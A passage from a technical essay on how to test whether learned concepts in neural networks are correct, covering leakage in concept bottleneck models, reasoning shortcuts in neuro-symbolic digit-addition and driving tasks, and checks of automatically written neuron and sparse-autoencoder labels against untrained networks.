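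Correcting a concept value tests how f uses it, which comparing the value with annotations cannot do. Leakage is not the only possible cause of a bad result. After sequential or joint training, f has learned from predicted values and may handle exact ones badly. The bird models of Koh and colleagues passed on unbounded scores, so the researchers had to choose a score to stand for "present", and they took a high one from the training data. When the models passed on probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The researchers also found that corrections helped less in x-ray models with a simpler f, and they could not explain why.

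### Measuring leakage

A more direct approach is to measure the surplus. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c),$$

where y is the label, c the true concept values and ĉ the predicted ones. H stands for uncertainty, so the formula gives the amount by which the predicted values reduce uncertainty about the label for somebody who already has the true values. For the two species, the true value leaves one bit of uncertainty and the outputs 0.95 and 0.65 remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit. After rounding it is zero. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same quantity.

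Makonnen and colleagues estimate this leakage by training one classifier to predict the label from c and another to predict it from c and ĉ together, then comparing their errors. On artificial data with a known source of leakage, the estimates fell as leakage decreased in nearly all settings. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The method would also miss leakage that the classifier is too weak to decode.

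Other measures subtract a score for true concepts from a score for predicted ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one classifier on predicted concepts and another on true concepts, and counts any advantage of the first as leakage. In its example, the output for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does.

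The difference between how much a module's output and the true concept each reveal about the label can be zero even when the module reports something other than the concept. Suppose there are four equally common species, one for each combination of black or white wings and long or short beak. A "black wings" module that actually reports beak length carries one bit about the species, as much as true wing colour would. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, whereas the formula above gives one bit. A score can also be low for an irrelevant reason. In *Measuring What Matters*, the ECBM architecture scored 0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model, because ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

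The obvious remedy is to round the concept predictor's outputs. A rounded output can leak only through its mistakes, because an output that always equals the concept's true value carries no other information. Rounding tends to reduce accuracy, but Havasi and colleagues recovered most of the loss by conditioning each concept prediction on the earlier ones. Their bird model then reached 81.7% accuracy on species and got every attribute right in 81.4% of photographs. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) replaces the trained label predictor with a fixed table of each class's concepts. Two classes with the same concepts then receive the same score, whatever values the concept predictor outputs.

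### Reporting the concept and nothing else

The output of a correct module must therefore indicate whether the concept is present and give later stages no other information. The "black wings" module with outputs of 0.95 and 0.65 meets only the first condition, and a module that outputs 0.5 for every picture meets only the second. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on information theory for two similar terms: a representation is *sufficient* if it keeps all the information about its concept, and *minimal* if it contains no other information.

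The second part can be made more or less strict. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues covers only information about one label, so a module could pass when the task is naming species and fail on a later task that reuses its output. The strictest version would require that, once the true concept value is known, the output gives no further information about the picture. But that would rule out legitimate uncertainty, because a predictor that outputs 0.6 when a photograph is blurred gives f information about the photograph. A tester who wants to allow this has to put it in the specification, for example by asking for the probability that the wings are black given what the picture shows. The output 0.65 would still be wrong for the species in the example, because every bird that receives it has black wings.

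Both parts can be stated without reference to a network's weights. The annotations define the concept, and the tester can set the threshold of 0.5 in advance. Applying the second part, however, requires knowing everything the module sends onward. This is easy in a concept bottleneck model, because its designers built a single channel, but harder in a network with many routes from input to output. In such a network, a module's output may carry only the concept while later stages get the extra information elsewhere, as the flexible counter did from the visual features.

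### Is the concept list to blame?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that much of this criticism is misdirected. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", a faithful report of the listed concepts won't identify the reptiles. To be accurate, the model has to get the missing information some other way.

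Espinosa Zarlenga's main example is a bird model with 22 attributes and 500 extra units that have no assigned meaning. It named 73.3% of birds correctly, against 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same 22 attributes and no extra units. Its attribute predictions were almost as good (AUC 0.937 against 0.939). It also responded well to corrections, because training penalized wrong labels when all the attributes had their true values. He calls leakage "benign" when the missing information is present but separate from the component that a correction changes.

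He is right that banning all extra information can make a model useless, and that leakage need not spoil corrections. But an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the leakage. Havasi and colleagues used two datasets with complete lists, meaning that the input added nothing about the label once the concepts were known, and the soft models still leaked. They blame a concept predictor that treats each concept separately and so cannot express that, say, fur and scales never occur together. Mahinpei and colleagues likewise gave one model all three concepts that determined its label. Each concept's output still helped to predict the other two concepts (AUC above 0.6, where 0.5 is chance), although the three were independent in the data.

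If the concept list really is incomplete, that explains why the module leaks, but its output still carries information about more than wing colour. The missing information can travel by a separate route. Havasi and colleagues add unlabelled yes-or-no concepts alongside the named ones, and can leave them out of a prediction to see what the named ones support. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such routes as leakage too, so part of the disagreement is about what "leakage" means. Under the two-part criterion, his 500 extra units don't count against the 22 attribute modules, as long as those modules carry only their attributes.

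A separate route doesn't guarantee this. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit for a missing concept, the unit did not reliably learn that concept, and the labelled units remained impure. Espinosa Zarlenga checks that the 22 attribute outputs match the annotations, that corrections help, and that f weights the attributes much as a model without the extra units does. None of these checks directly measures what else the 22 outputs carry.

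## Right answers from wrong concepts in digit addition and driving

Koh and colleagues trained their concept predictors on human annotations of every concept. Such annotations are expensive, and a *neuro-symbolic predictor* usually does without them. Its concept extractor f, a neural network, assigns values to named concepts in the input. Its inference layer β then derives the final label from those values using a fixed logical rule that people wrote in advance. The training data contain only inputs and final labels, so the extractor is never trained on the correct concept values.

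The usual demonstration is adding two handwritten digits. The input is a pair of images, the concepts are the two digits, and the rule is addition. DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, computes the probability of the label 9 by adding up every way of reaching it:

$$p(9\mid x)=\sum_{a=0}^{9}p(C_1=a,\ C_2=9-a\mid x).$$

For a pair labelled 9, training pushes this total towards 1. The total is the same whether the extractor reads the images as 4 and 5 or as 3 and 6.

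Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) show in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that the rule often fails to keep the concepts to their intended meanings, contrary to what they describe as a general belief. In a *reasoning shortcut*, the system uses the wrong concepts to reach labels that are right and obey the rule.

### Sixty ways to read four digits

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) introduces shortcuts with a training set of two facts, 4+5=9 and 3+2=5. The extractor reads each image separately, so it gives a digit the same value wherever the digit appears. It can read a 4 as any value from 0 to 9 if it reads a 5 as the difference from 9, which allows 10 readings. It can read a 3 as any value from 0 to 5 if it reads a 2 as the difference from 5, which allows 6. So 10×6=60 readings fit both facts, and one of them is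 intended. The extractor could instead read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

A third fact, 2+4=6, links the two pairs and leaves six readings:

| 2 read as | 3 read as | 4 read as | 5 read as | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 | |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 and 5 merge |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | intended |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 and 4 merge |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 | |

A fourth fact, 2+2=4, leaves only the intended reading. These counts come from arithmetic and cover the readings that training could reach, but they don't predict which one it will reach.

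The number of readings falls from 60 to 1 only if the extractor takes one image at a time. An extractor that takes both images at once can give a 4 one value next to a 5 and another next to a 2, so each new fact also adds ways to assign values. The same arithmetic then gives 60 readings for two facts, 420 for three and 2,100 for four.

### The map from true concepts to learned ones

To say what correct concepts are, Marconato and colleagues start from an account of where the data come from. Every input x has ground-truth concepts g, which a ground-truth extractor f* would return, and a ground-truth rule β* turns g into the label. The trained extractor f returns learned concepts instead. To compare the two, take all the inputs that share the same g and average what the trained extractor returns for them:

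$$\alpha_f(g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*(X\mid g)}[f(x)].$$

The function $\alpha_f$ maps ground-truth concepts to learned ones. The learned concepts are correct when this map is the identity, so that it maps every 4 to a 4. A reasoning shortcut is any other learnable map α that still gives the right label, β(α(g)) = β*(g), for every combination of concepts g in the training data.

The analysis relies on three assumptions. In the table, $\Delta_C$ is the set of all probability distributions over concept values, $\Delta_Y$ is the corresponding set for labels, and Vert denotes the distributions that put all their probability on one value.

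| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The input affects the label only through the ground-truth concepts, and the label obeys the rule K | $p^*(X,G,Y)=p^*(Y\mid G;K)\,p^*(G\mid X)\,p^*(X)$ |
| Extrapolability | Every input has one definite set of concept values | $f^*:X\to \mathrm{Vert}(\Delta_C)$ |
| Determinism | Every set of concept values has one definite label | $\beta^*:C\to \mathrm{Vert}(\Delta_Y)$ |

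Clearly written digits satisfy all three conditions. A scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 violates extrapolability. Completeness fails when a driver brakes for a fallen tree but the only concepts are pedestrians and red lights.

This definition doesn't depend on how the extractor works inside, and the rule's vocabulary fixes in advance what each variable means. If the rule uses a variable called "pedestrian", the tester can only compare that variable with the presence of pedestrians. The definition also covers combinations that never occur in training, so an extractor can be right on every training image and still have a shortcut.

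Some inference layers use probabilities, some use degrees of truth, and some work backwards from the label to infer the concepts. They can treat uncertain concepts differently, but they all apply the same rule when the extractor is certain. Changing the inference layer therefore doesn't remove any shortcut in which each combination of true concepts leads to one definite combination of learned ones.

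### Pedestrians and red lights

BDD-OIA is a dataset of dashcam pictures labelled with whether the car may proceed. In a simplified version, the rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. One faulty extractor might swap the two concepts, reporting each pedestrian as a red light and each red light as a pedestrian. Another might merge them, reporting a red light whenever it sees either and never reporting a pedestrian. Both lead to the right decision in every scene, so training on these labels would not correct either extractor, even if the training set included every possible combination of pedestrians and red lights.

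Now suppose somebody installs the extractor in an ambulance, which may drive through a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | Right decision, ordinary rule | Right decision, emergency | Swapped concepts, emergency | Merged concepts, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | go | go | go |
| Red light | stop | go | **stop** | go |
| Pedestrian | stop | stop | **go** | **go** |
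| Both | stop | stop | stop | **go** |

The decisions in bold are wrong. If the four scenes are equally common, both extractors reach 100% label accuracy under the ordinary rule. The swapped extractor is right about each concept half the time. The merged one is right about pedestrians half the time and about red lights three-quarters of the time.

Testing with the emergency rule exposes the error without concept annotations, but passing the test wouldn't show that the concepts are correct. Both rules require the car to stop whenever a pedestrian is present, whatever the light shows, so an extractor could misreport the light in every scene with a pedestrian and still pass under both.

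The choice of the second rule matters for digits too. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on the product as well as the sum, and claim that only the intended reading then survives for the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). That is wrong if the extractor learns from only those two pairs. Swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 3 and 2, so four readings survive. Adding a label for whether the first digit is larger than the second would leave only the intended reading. Training on the sum and that label, without the product, would leave 15.

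Shortcuts can also undermine formal verification, in which engineers prove that a system has some property. With the merged extractor, they could prove that the car stops whenever its "pedestrian" variable is on. The proof would be valid, but the variable never comes on, so the proof does not ensure that the car stops for a person in the road once the emergency rule applies.

Shortcuts also arise in actual training. Marconato and colleagues found them in their 2023 experiments, even with large, unbiased datasets. In the benchmark results summarised in their 2026 overview, training on concept annotations removed every shortcut in digit addition, and so did tying each concept to a few labelled examples. On BDD-OIA, neither of these methods removed every shortcut, nor did two others that need no annotations. Some of these failures may come from perception, because street scenes are much harder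 to read than single digits.

Researchers can partly check concepts without annotations by training several predictors to high label accuracy and comparing the concepts they report. If two predictors disagree about a concept, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all of them may have learned the same shortcut. A method called bears therefore trains its predictors, usually five to ten, to differ as much as the labels allow. In the driving example, they should agree about green lights and disagree about pedestrians. A single predictor's confidence would not reveal this problem, because predictors tend to be very confident even about wrong concepts.

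### Counting the shortcuts

To count the shortcuts in a task, Marconato and colleagues go through every definite map α that an extractor could learn and keep those that get all the training labels right:

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\{\beta^*(\alpha(g))=\beta^*(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}-1.$$

In the driving example, two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations. A clear road can only map to itself, because no other combination lets the car go. Each of the three combinations that require stopping can map to any of the three, so 3×3×3=27 maps fit. Subtracting 1 for the intended map leaves 26 shortcuts. In general, a label that M combinations share multiplies the number of fitting maps by $M^M$. If the presence of a green light is a third concept and only one of the eight combinations lets the car go, then $7^7$ = 823,543 maps fit.

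The formula shows several ways to reduce the number. One is to change the rule so that each combination of concepts has its own label. Joining two concepts with "or" allows shortcuts, but with the label $2C_1+C_2$, correct labels require correct concepts. In the driving example, this would mean recording why the car stopped. More varied data can also help, as the extra addition facts did. So can limiting what the extractor can learn, such as by making it read each image separately, or adding a training penalty that some of the maps cannot satisfy.

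The count leaves out extractors that split probability between concept values. An extractor might give a probability of one half to "pedestrian only" and one half to "red light only" whenever it sees either, and the car would still stop with certainty. In DeepProbLog and similar systems, given the three assumptions, every such extractor is a mixture of definite maps that fit the labels, so if the count is zero, no mixture can fit them with wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues proved a more general version for any inference layer that meets one condition. When two sets of concept values give different labels, splitting probability between them must leave the layer less certain than it could be with one of the two alone. Under this condition, if no definite shortcuts exist, an extractor that fits the labels perfectly has the right concepts.

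### When labels are enough

As Marconato and colleagues explain, Yang and colleagues in 2024 compared how badly a predictor does on the final labels (label error) with how badly it does on the concepts (concept error). They defined the *knowledge complexity* of a rule as the number of concept combinations that a label rules out, averaged over the labels in the data. With |C| possible combinations, the maximum is |C|−1, reached when every label leaves exactly one. They proved that when the knowledge complexity is below that maximum, some extractor has zero label error and unlimited concept error. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out only one, so the average is below the maximum of 3.

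This result is less serious than it sounds. The error is unlimited because the measure is logarithmic and goes to infinity when an extractor gives the true concepts a probability of zero. If the error were measured as the share of wrong readings, it could not exceed 100%, and the extractor would still have to read a clear road correctly. The theorem also allows the extractor to be any function, and it proves that a bad extractor exists without showing that training would find it.

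In 2023, Wang and colleagues obtained a positive result for extractors that use the same network to read each of k independent parts of an input, such as k digit images, separately. Their condition is that the rule must give (c, …, c) and (c′, …, c′) different labels for any two different values c and c′. Addition satisfies this, since 2+2 and 3+3 differ. A rule that only reports whether two bits are different does not, because it gives 0 and 0 the same label as 1 and 1. Under that rule, an extractor that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 would get every label right with no correct concepts.

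When the condition holds, label error limits concept error:

$$R_{\text{concept}}\le O\big(R_{\text{label}}^{1/k}\big).$$

Each R is a share of wrong answers, and the O allows for a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, a label error of 1% on pairs of digits is compatible with a concept error of about 10%. The condition guarantees a wrong label only when the extractor misreads both images of a double in the same way. An extractor that misreads one image in ten does this in at most about one pair in a hundred. The theorem also gives a sufficient number of training examples, which grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^k$ for a target concept error ε. Halving the target error multiplies that number by about 4 for pairs and by about 16 for groups of four.

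These results are the closest thing to a guarantee that right answers come from right concepts, but they depend on how the extractor is built. The definition of a correct concept is the same for any extractor, so one that reads both digits at once should meet the same standard, but right answers are much weaker evidence that it does.

### Swaps, rotations and merges

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the training facts as the clues of a puzzle whose solutions are the possible readings. The facts determine the concepts if the puzzle has exactly one solution. For the digits 0 to 3 and the facts 0+3=3 and 1+2=3, eight readings fit, even if no two digits may share a value. The two facts have no digit in common, so the values in one can be swapped without affecting the other. If a person gives the true value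 of the image of 0, two readings remain. If they also give the value of the image of 1, only one remains.

An obvious test for shortcuts is to swap two values throughout a solution and check whether the facts still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that a puzzle with only one solution always passes this test, meaning that no swap works. But some puzzles with several solutions also pass. Suppose there are three images, and each has a value one higher than the image before, with 2 followed by 0. The values could be (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1). Swapping two values never turns one solution into another, but adding 1 to every value does. Knowing the true value of one image is enough to determine the other two.

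These results mostly concern one-to-one readings, in which different digits get different values. Takemura and colleagues argue that this restriction does no harm when the intended reading is the only solution, but that holds only if the search for other solutions included readings that give different digits the same value. In one of their examples, the facts are 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6, with values from 0 to 4. The intended reading is the only one-to-one solution. However, a network that read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 would also satisfy all four facts, and ordinary training does not rule this out. Their search program can also look for readings that merge digits, and it should do so when it is used to check trained networks.

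Even a good search program may be unable to rule out unintended solutions to a large task. Takemura and colleagues show that deciding whether a puzzle has only the intended solution is coNP-complete. An alternative solution is quick to check once found, but no known method is fast in every case at proving that none exists.

### When the rule is learned too

Concept bottleneck models and some neuro-symbolic systems learn the rule that maps concepts to labels. Errors in the concepts and in the rule can then cancel out, which Bortolotti and colleagues call a joint reasoning shortcut. Suppose an extractor reads every 2 as a 7 and every 7 as a 2, and the learned addition table also swaps the two values. Every sum is then right, including sums that never appeared in training.

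Calling this an error would be odd if nobody had told the system which value stands for which digit. The difference is a matter of convention, as with the Doubler's half-units. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore require the concepts and the rule to be correct only up to certain changes. The learned concepts may come in a different order, and the values of each may be changed reversibly, as long as the rule changes to match.

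Other joint shortcuts do cause errors. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which the model must report whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model could identify odd and even digits correctly and still learn the rule "the sum is odd if the first digit is odd and the second is even". This rule fits all the training data but fails on 2+3. Concept annotations wouldn't help, because the concepts are already right. A model with the correct rule built in would still get 2+3 right if it mistook every odd digit for an even one and vice versa.

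### Repair by renaming

If an extractor has only mixed up the names of concepts, it may be possible to correct them after training. For example, someone could run it on a few annotated images, notice that it outputs 4 for every 2, and make a table that maps 4 back to 2. Marconato and colleagues report that researchers have sometimes relied on this, and warn that it works only if the extractor gives different concepts different names.

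Of the 60 readings that fit the first two addition facts, 36 give the four digits four different values. One of those is correct, and renaming the values would correct the other 35. The remaining 24 give two digits the same value. If an extractor outputs 3 for both 2 and 4, no renaming table can recover which digit was in the image, although the extractor's probabilities might still differ between the two.

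For concepts that occur together, keeping every combination apart isn't enough. The 27 maps that fit the driving rule divide as follows:

| Map | Number | Would renaming the two concepts repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | not needed |
| Pedestrians and red lights swapped | 1 | yes |
| All combinations distinct but scrambled | 4 | no |
| Some combinations merged | 21 | no |

One of the four scrambled maps outputs "both" when there is only a pedestrian, and "pedestrian only" when there are both. Its pedestrian variable is always right, but the true state of the light depends on both variables together, so renaming the variables won't recover it. A table that assigns a meaning to each combination of the two variables would, but this repair also requires allowing a richer reading rule.

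A fixed table of names can't recognise a digit, so there is little risk that it will replace the extractor. It can still fit a small sample by chance, which new annotated images would test. A table for whole combinations of concepts needs more care, because the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept.

Merging is easier to detect than swapping. A collapse score measures the share of concept combinations that the extractor never reports. If all four scenes occur, the score is 0.5 for the merged driving extractor but 0 for the swapped one, which is just as wrong. Researchers can prevent merging by requiring the system to redraw the input from its concept values, since a value that stands for both 2 and 4 doesn't determine which digit to draw. For the two addition facts, this would rule out the 24 merged readings and leave the 36 that keep the digits apart. Redrawing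 is much less practical for street scenes, where a pedestrian is hard to separate from the background.

In some tasks, a shortcut only swaps the names of concepts. Umili and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that had to collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door. Because the order didn't matter, the agent could swap the names of the two objects without losing any reward. Marconato and colleagues note that such swaps are harmless in a single task but can harm transfer to new ones. They compare this with Stevan Harnad's 1990 distinction between discriminating things (giving different things different symbols) and identifying them (giving each the right symbol). An agent that swaps the pickaxe and the gem still tells them apart, but gives each the wrong symbol.

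### Is there a true set of concepts?

The main objection to this criterion is that it assumes a true set of concepts behind the data. Under the ordinary driving rule, the merged extractor's "red light" variable perfectly detects reasons to stop. That may be what the variable represents on a functional account, like those philosophers apply to the frog's fly detector. The variable is wrong under the criterion because someone specified two concepts, although the task needed only one.

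One reply is that the definition assumes only that somebody can fix a function from inputs to concept values without looking at the network, not that the world contains these concepts and no others. People can say whether somebody is standing in the road, and their answer doesn't depend on how the car was trained.

The designers also chose the names and used them. If the car reports that it stopped for a red light and there was none, the report is false, even if the merged concept was convenient for training. This reply is strong for systems that give explanations in the rule's vocabulary, but weaker for systems whose variables nobody reads.

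A third reply is that the distinction between pedestrians and red lights matters for transfer, because some rules, such as the ambulance's, treat them differently. Marconato and colleagues accept that some distinctions, such as the type of obstacle on the road, may not matter for the decision. But this reply makes correctness depend on a set of rules, and even a sensible set can fail to determine the concepts. The ordinary and emergency rules together still allow four of the 27 maps. To single out the intended map, someone has to add a rule that depends on the light when a pedestrian is present, or insist on the original list.

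None of these replies helps when the learned concepts and the true ones are of different kinds. The identity map makes sense only if both sets have the same possible values, and Marconato and colleagues describe the case where they differ as open and unexplored. An extractor with a single "obstacle" variable is one example. An ordinary network that maps images directly to decisions is a harder one, because it has no "pedestrian" variable to compare with what is on the road until somebody chooses a way to read its activations.

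## Labels written after training, tested on untrained networks

The units of an ordinary network have no names, so researchers label them after training. Large networks have too many units to label by hand. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the usual automatic method to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 had GPT-4 write labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model.

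A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Many researchers therefore label the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a simple second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list,

$$x\approx\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is a direction and $z_j$ is how strongly it is present. Training rewards an accurate sum in which almost every $z_j$ is zero. Each direction is called a feature, and the hope is that each one corresponds to a single concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, 32 for every dimension of the layer.

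Their labelling procedure is typical:

1. Collect up to 15 of the text passages that activate a feature most strongly.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
3. Give the description to a second copy of the language model, along with 100 passages, half of which activate the feature. Ask which ones do, and score the description by the share of right answers.

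The third step has other versions. In *simulation*, the language model predicts how strongly the unit responds to each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. In *fuzzing*, it receives passages with some words marked and judges whether the marks fit the description.

The first two steps produce a label but no evidence for it. The third step provides that evidence if its passages are new to the labeller, but sometimes they aren't. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that delphi, a public labelling program, uses the same random seed to choose the labelling and test passages, so the labeller had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature.

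### A thousand labels for eight images

Suppose a unit fires on some of eight images, and a labeller may choose among 1,000 labels that have nothing to do with the unit. For each image, a label has a one-half chance of agreeing with the unit, meaning that it applies where the unit fires and doesn't apply where the unit is silent. One label agrees on all eight with probability 1/256. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is

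$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{256}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.98.$$

On average, about four of the 1,000 labels will fit perfectly. On 30 fresh images, the chance that any of the 1,000 fits perfectly is about one in a million, and the chance that a single label chosen beforehand does is about one in a billion.

Real labels seldom fit perfectly, so suppose a label passes if it is right on at least 24 of 30 images. A random label chosen beforehand has a 0.07% chance of passing. But if the labeller tries all 1,000 labels on the 30 images and keeps the best, that label has a 51% chance of passing, so those images are no longer a fresh test of it.

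*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a famous case of this kind. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many spots in the brain without correcting for their number, found some that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. This correction is harder to make for labels, because nobody can count the descriptions a language model might have written.

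If the label "pedestrians" is fixed in advance and fits all 30 fresh images, it clearly describes when the unit fires. But the network may not use the unit, just as the Distributor did not use its spare cell, and only an intervention would show this. The pattern may also come from the input, in which case an untrained network would contain a unit with the same label, and testing for that requires examining such a network.

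### Checking GPT-4's best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's labels by observation and by intervention. They drew 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 (about the top 0.6%) whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in simulation.

In the observational test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those fitted the label. Precision, the share of fitting texts on which the neuron fired, was 0.64. Recall, the share of the texts it fired on that fitted the label, was 0.50, and the mean F1 was 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and another, labelled as responding to colour words, did not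 respond to "magenta".

These labels were far better than labels paired with neurons at random, which had an F1 of zero. But labels with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 labels had simulation scores above 0.8, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

The simulation score used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest responses and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains it, five random passages include one about 0.5% of the time. They instead generate sentences containing "2001" to test the label.

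The test may be somewhat too strict, since it counts any activation above zero as firing. GPT-4 wrote the labels from strong activations, so a label could describe strong activations accurately and still lose points for weak ones.

To test a label by intervention, the researchers needed tasks that depend on the labelled concept. In their example, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", and they would replace a neuron's value with the value it has when the year in the prompt is 2000. If that neuron represents the year, the output should change from 2024 to 2001. The share of swaps that have the predicted effect is called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

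They found no task in which swapping a single neuron had the predicted effect, so they swapped groups. On most tasks, neurons that GPT-4's labels linked to the concept did about as well as neurons picked at random, though labels about numbers were an exception. Neurons picked because their activity tracked the relevant words did much better, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect.

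The failure of single neurons is weak evidence against the labels, because the year may be spread over hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against them, because the layer did contain neurons that carried the concept, and GPT-4's labels mostly didn't help find them.

### The same scores from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked how well labels score when a network has learned nothing. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model. In the table, an embedding is the vector that represents a token, which is a word or part of a word.

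| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | redrawn at random | redrawn at random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | redrawn at random | trained |
| Control | trained | a new random vector each time a token occurs |

The redrawn weights keep the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. For each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 100 randomly chosen features and then judged the labels by fuzzing.

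In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, one on a single-layer language model and one on chess, in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones. The result varies between networks, so researchers have to run the comparison for each one.

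The control shows that the scores measure something real. Unlike all the other versions, it has no consistent vector for each token. In an untrained network, the word "papers" still enters as the same vector every time, and fixed random weights turn that vector into similar activations. A feature can therefore fire reliably on "papers". One feature of the step-0 network did, and its label correctly described this.

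Random weights can also preserve more general structure. Suppose the input is a mixture Dz, where z lists the few concepts present out of many and D turns that list into a vector. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz, which mixes the same concepts along new directions. An autoencoder can look for those directions whether or not W was learned. Heap and colleagues also consider that random networks may sharpen such structure, but leave open which effect matters more.

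So a label can be correct even if it scores highly in an untrained network. The feature does respond to "papers", but that isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about papers.

The networks did differ in what their features responded to. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the examples that activated it most and measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

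$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way.

Random networks also had worse labels for features that fired on many different tokens. Only the trained network had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. Those features are the best evidence of learned concepts in this experiment, but an average score hides them. Entropy alone wouldn't identify them, because the control had high entropy too.

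### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three other versions. In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions $d_j$ stayed at random values. In the "frozen encoder" version, the rule for when each feature fires was mostly random. In the "soft-frozen" version, the directions started at random and could turn only a little during training.

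Labels for the soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. But soft freezing still lets each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested interventions. They replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there. The fully trained version scored about 0.73, the soft-frozen version did at least as well, and the frozen decoder scored about 0.6. They used an additional training step to choose which features to swap, which makes success easier. Fitting an alignment map also makes success easier, and fitted maps can succeed even on random networks.

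The labels may still be correct, because even a random direction in a trained network may respond to something the network has learned. But these results show that a high label score, or even a successful edit, is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the units the network uses. In an artificial test with 3,200 known directions, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of them while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data.

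### What a fair test of a label needs

Post hoc labels can be defended as hypotheses, which may be derived from the network as long as they are tested independently of it. Labelling after training also has an advantage over using a list fixed in advance, since Feldhus and Kopf point out that such a list can miss concepts nobody thought to include.

This defence is right, but it requires a strict test. First, the label and its meaning have to be fixed. One of GPT-4's labels was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A generous tester could count this label as correct whether or not the neuron fires on a question mark, because "sentence-ending punctuation" includes question marks and "specifically periods" excludes them. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language may be better than English for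 stating such claims. A less drastic remedy is to list, before looking at any responses, which doubtful cases the label covers.

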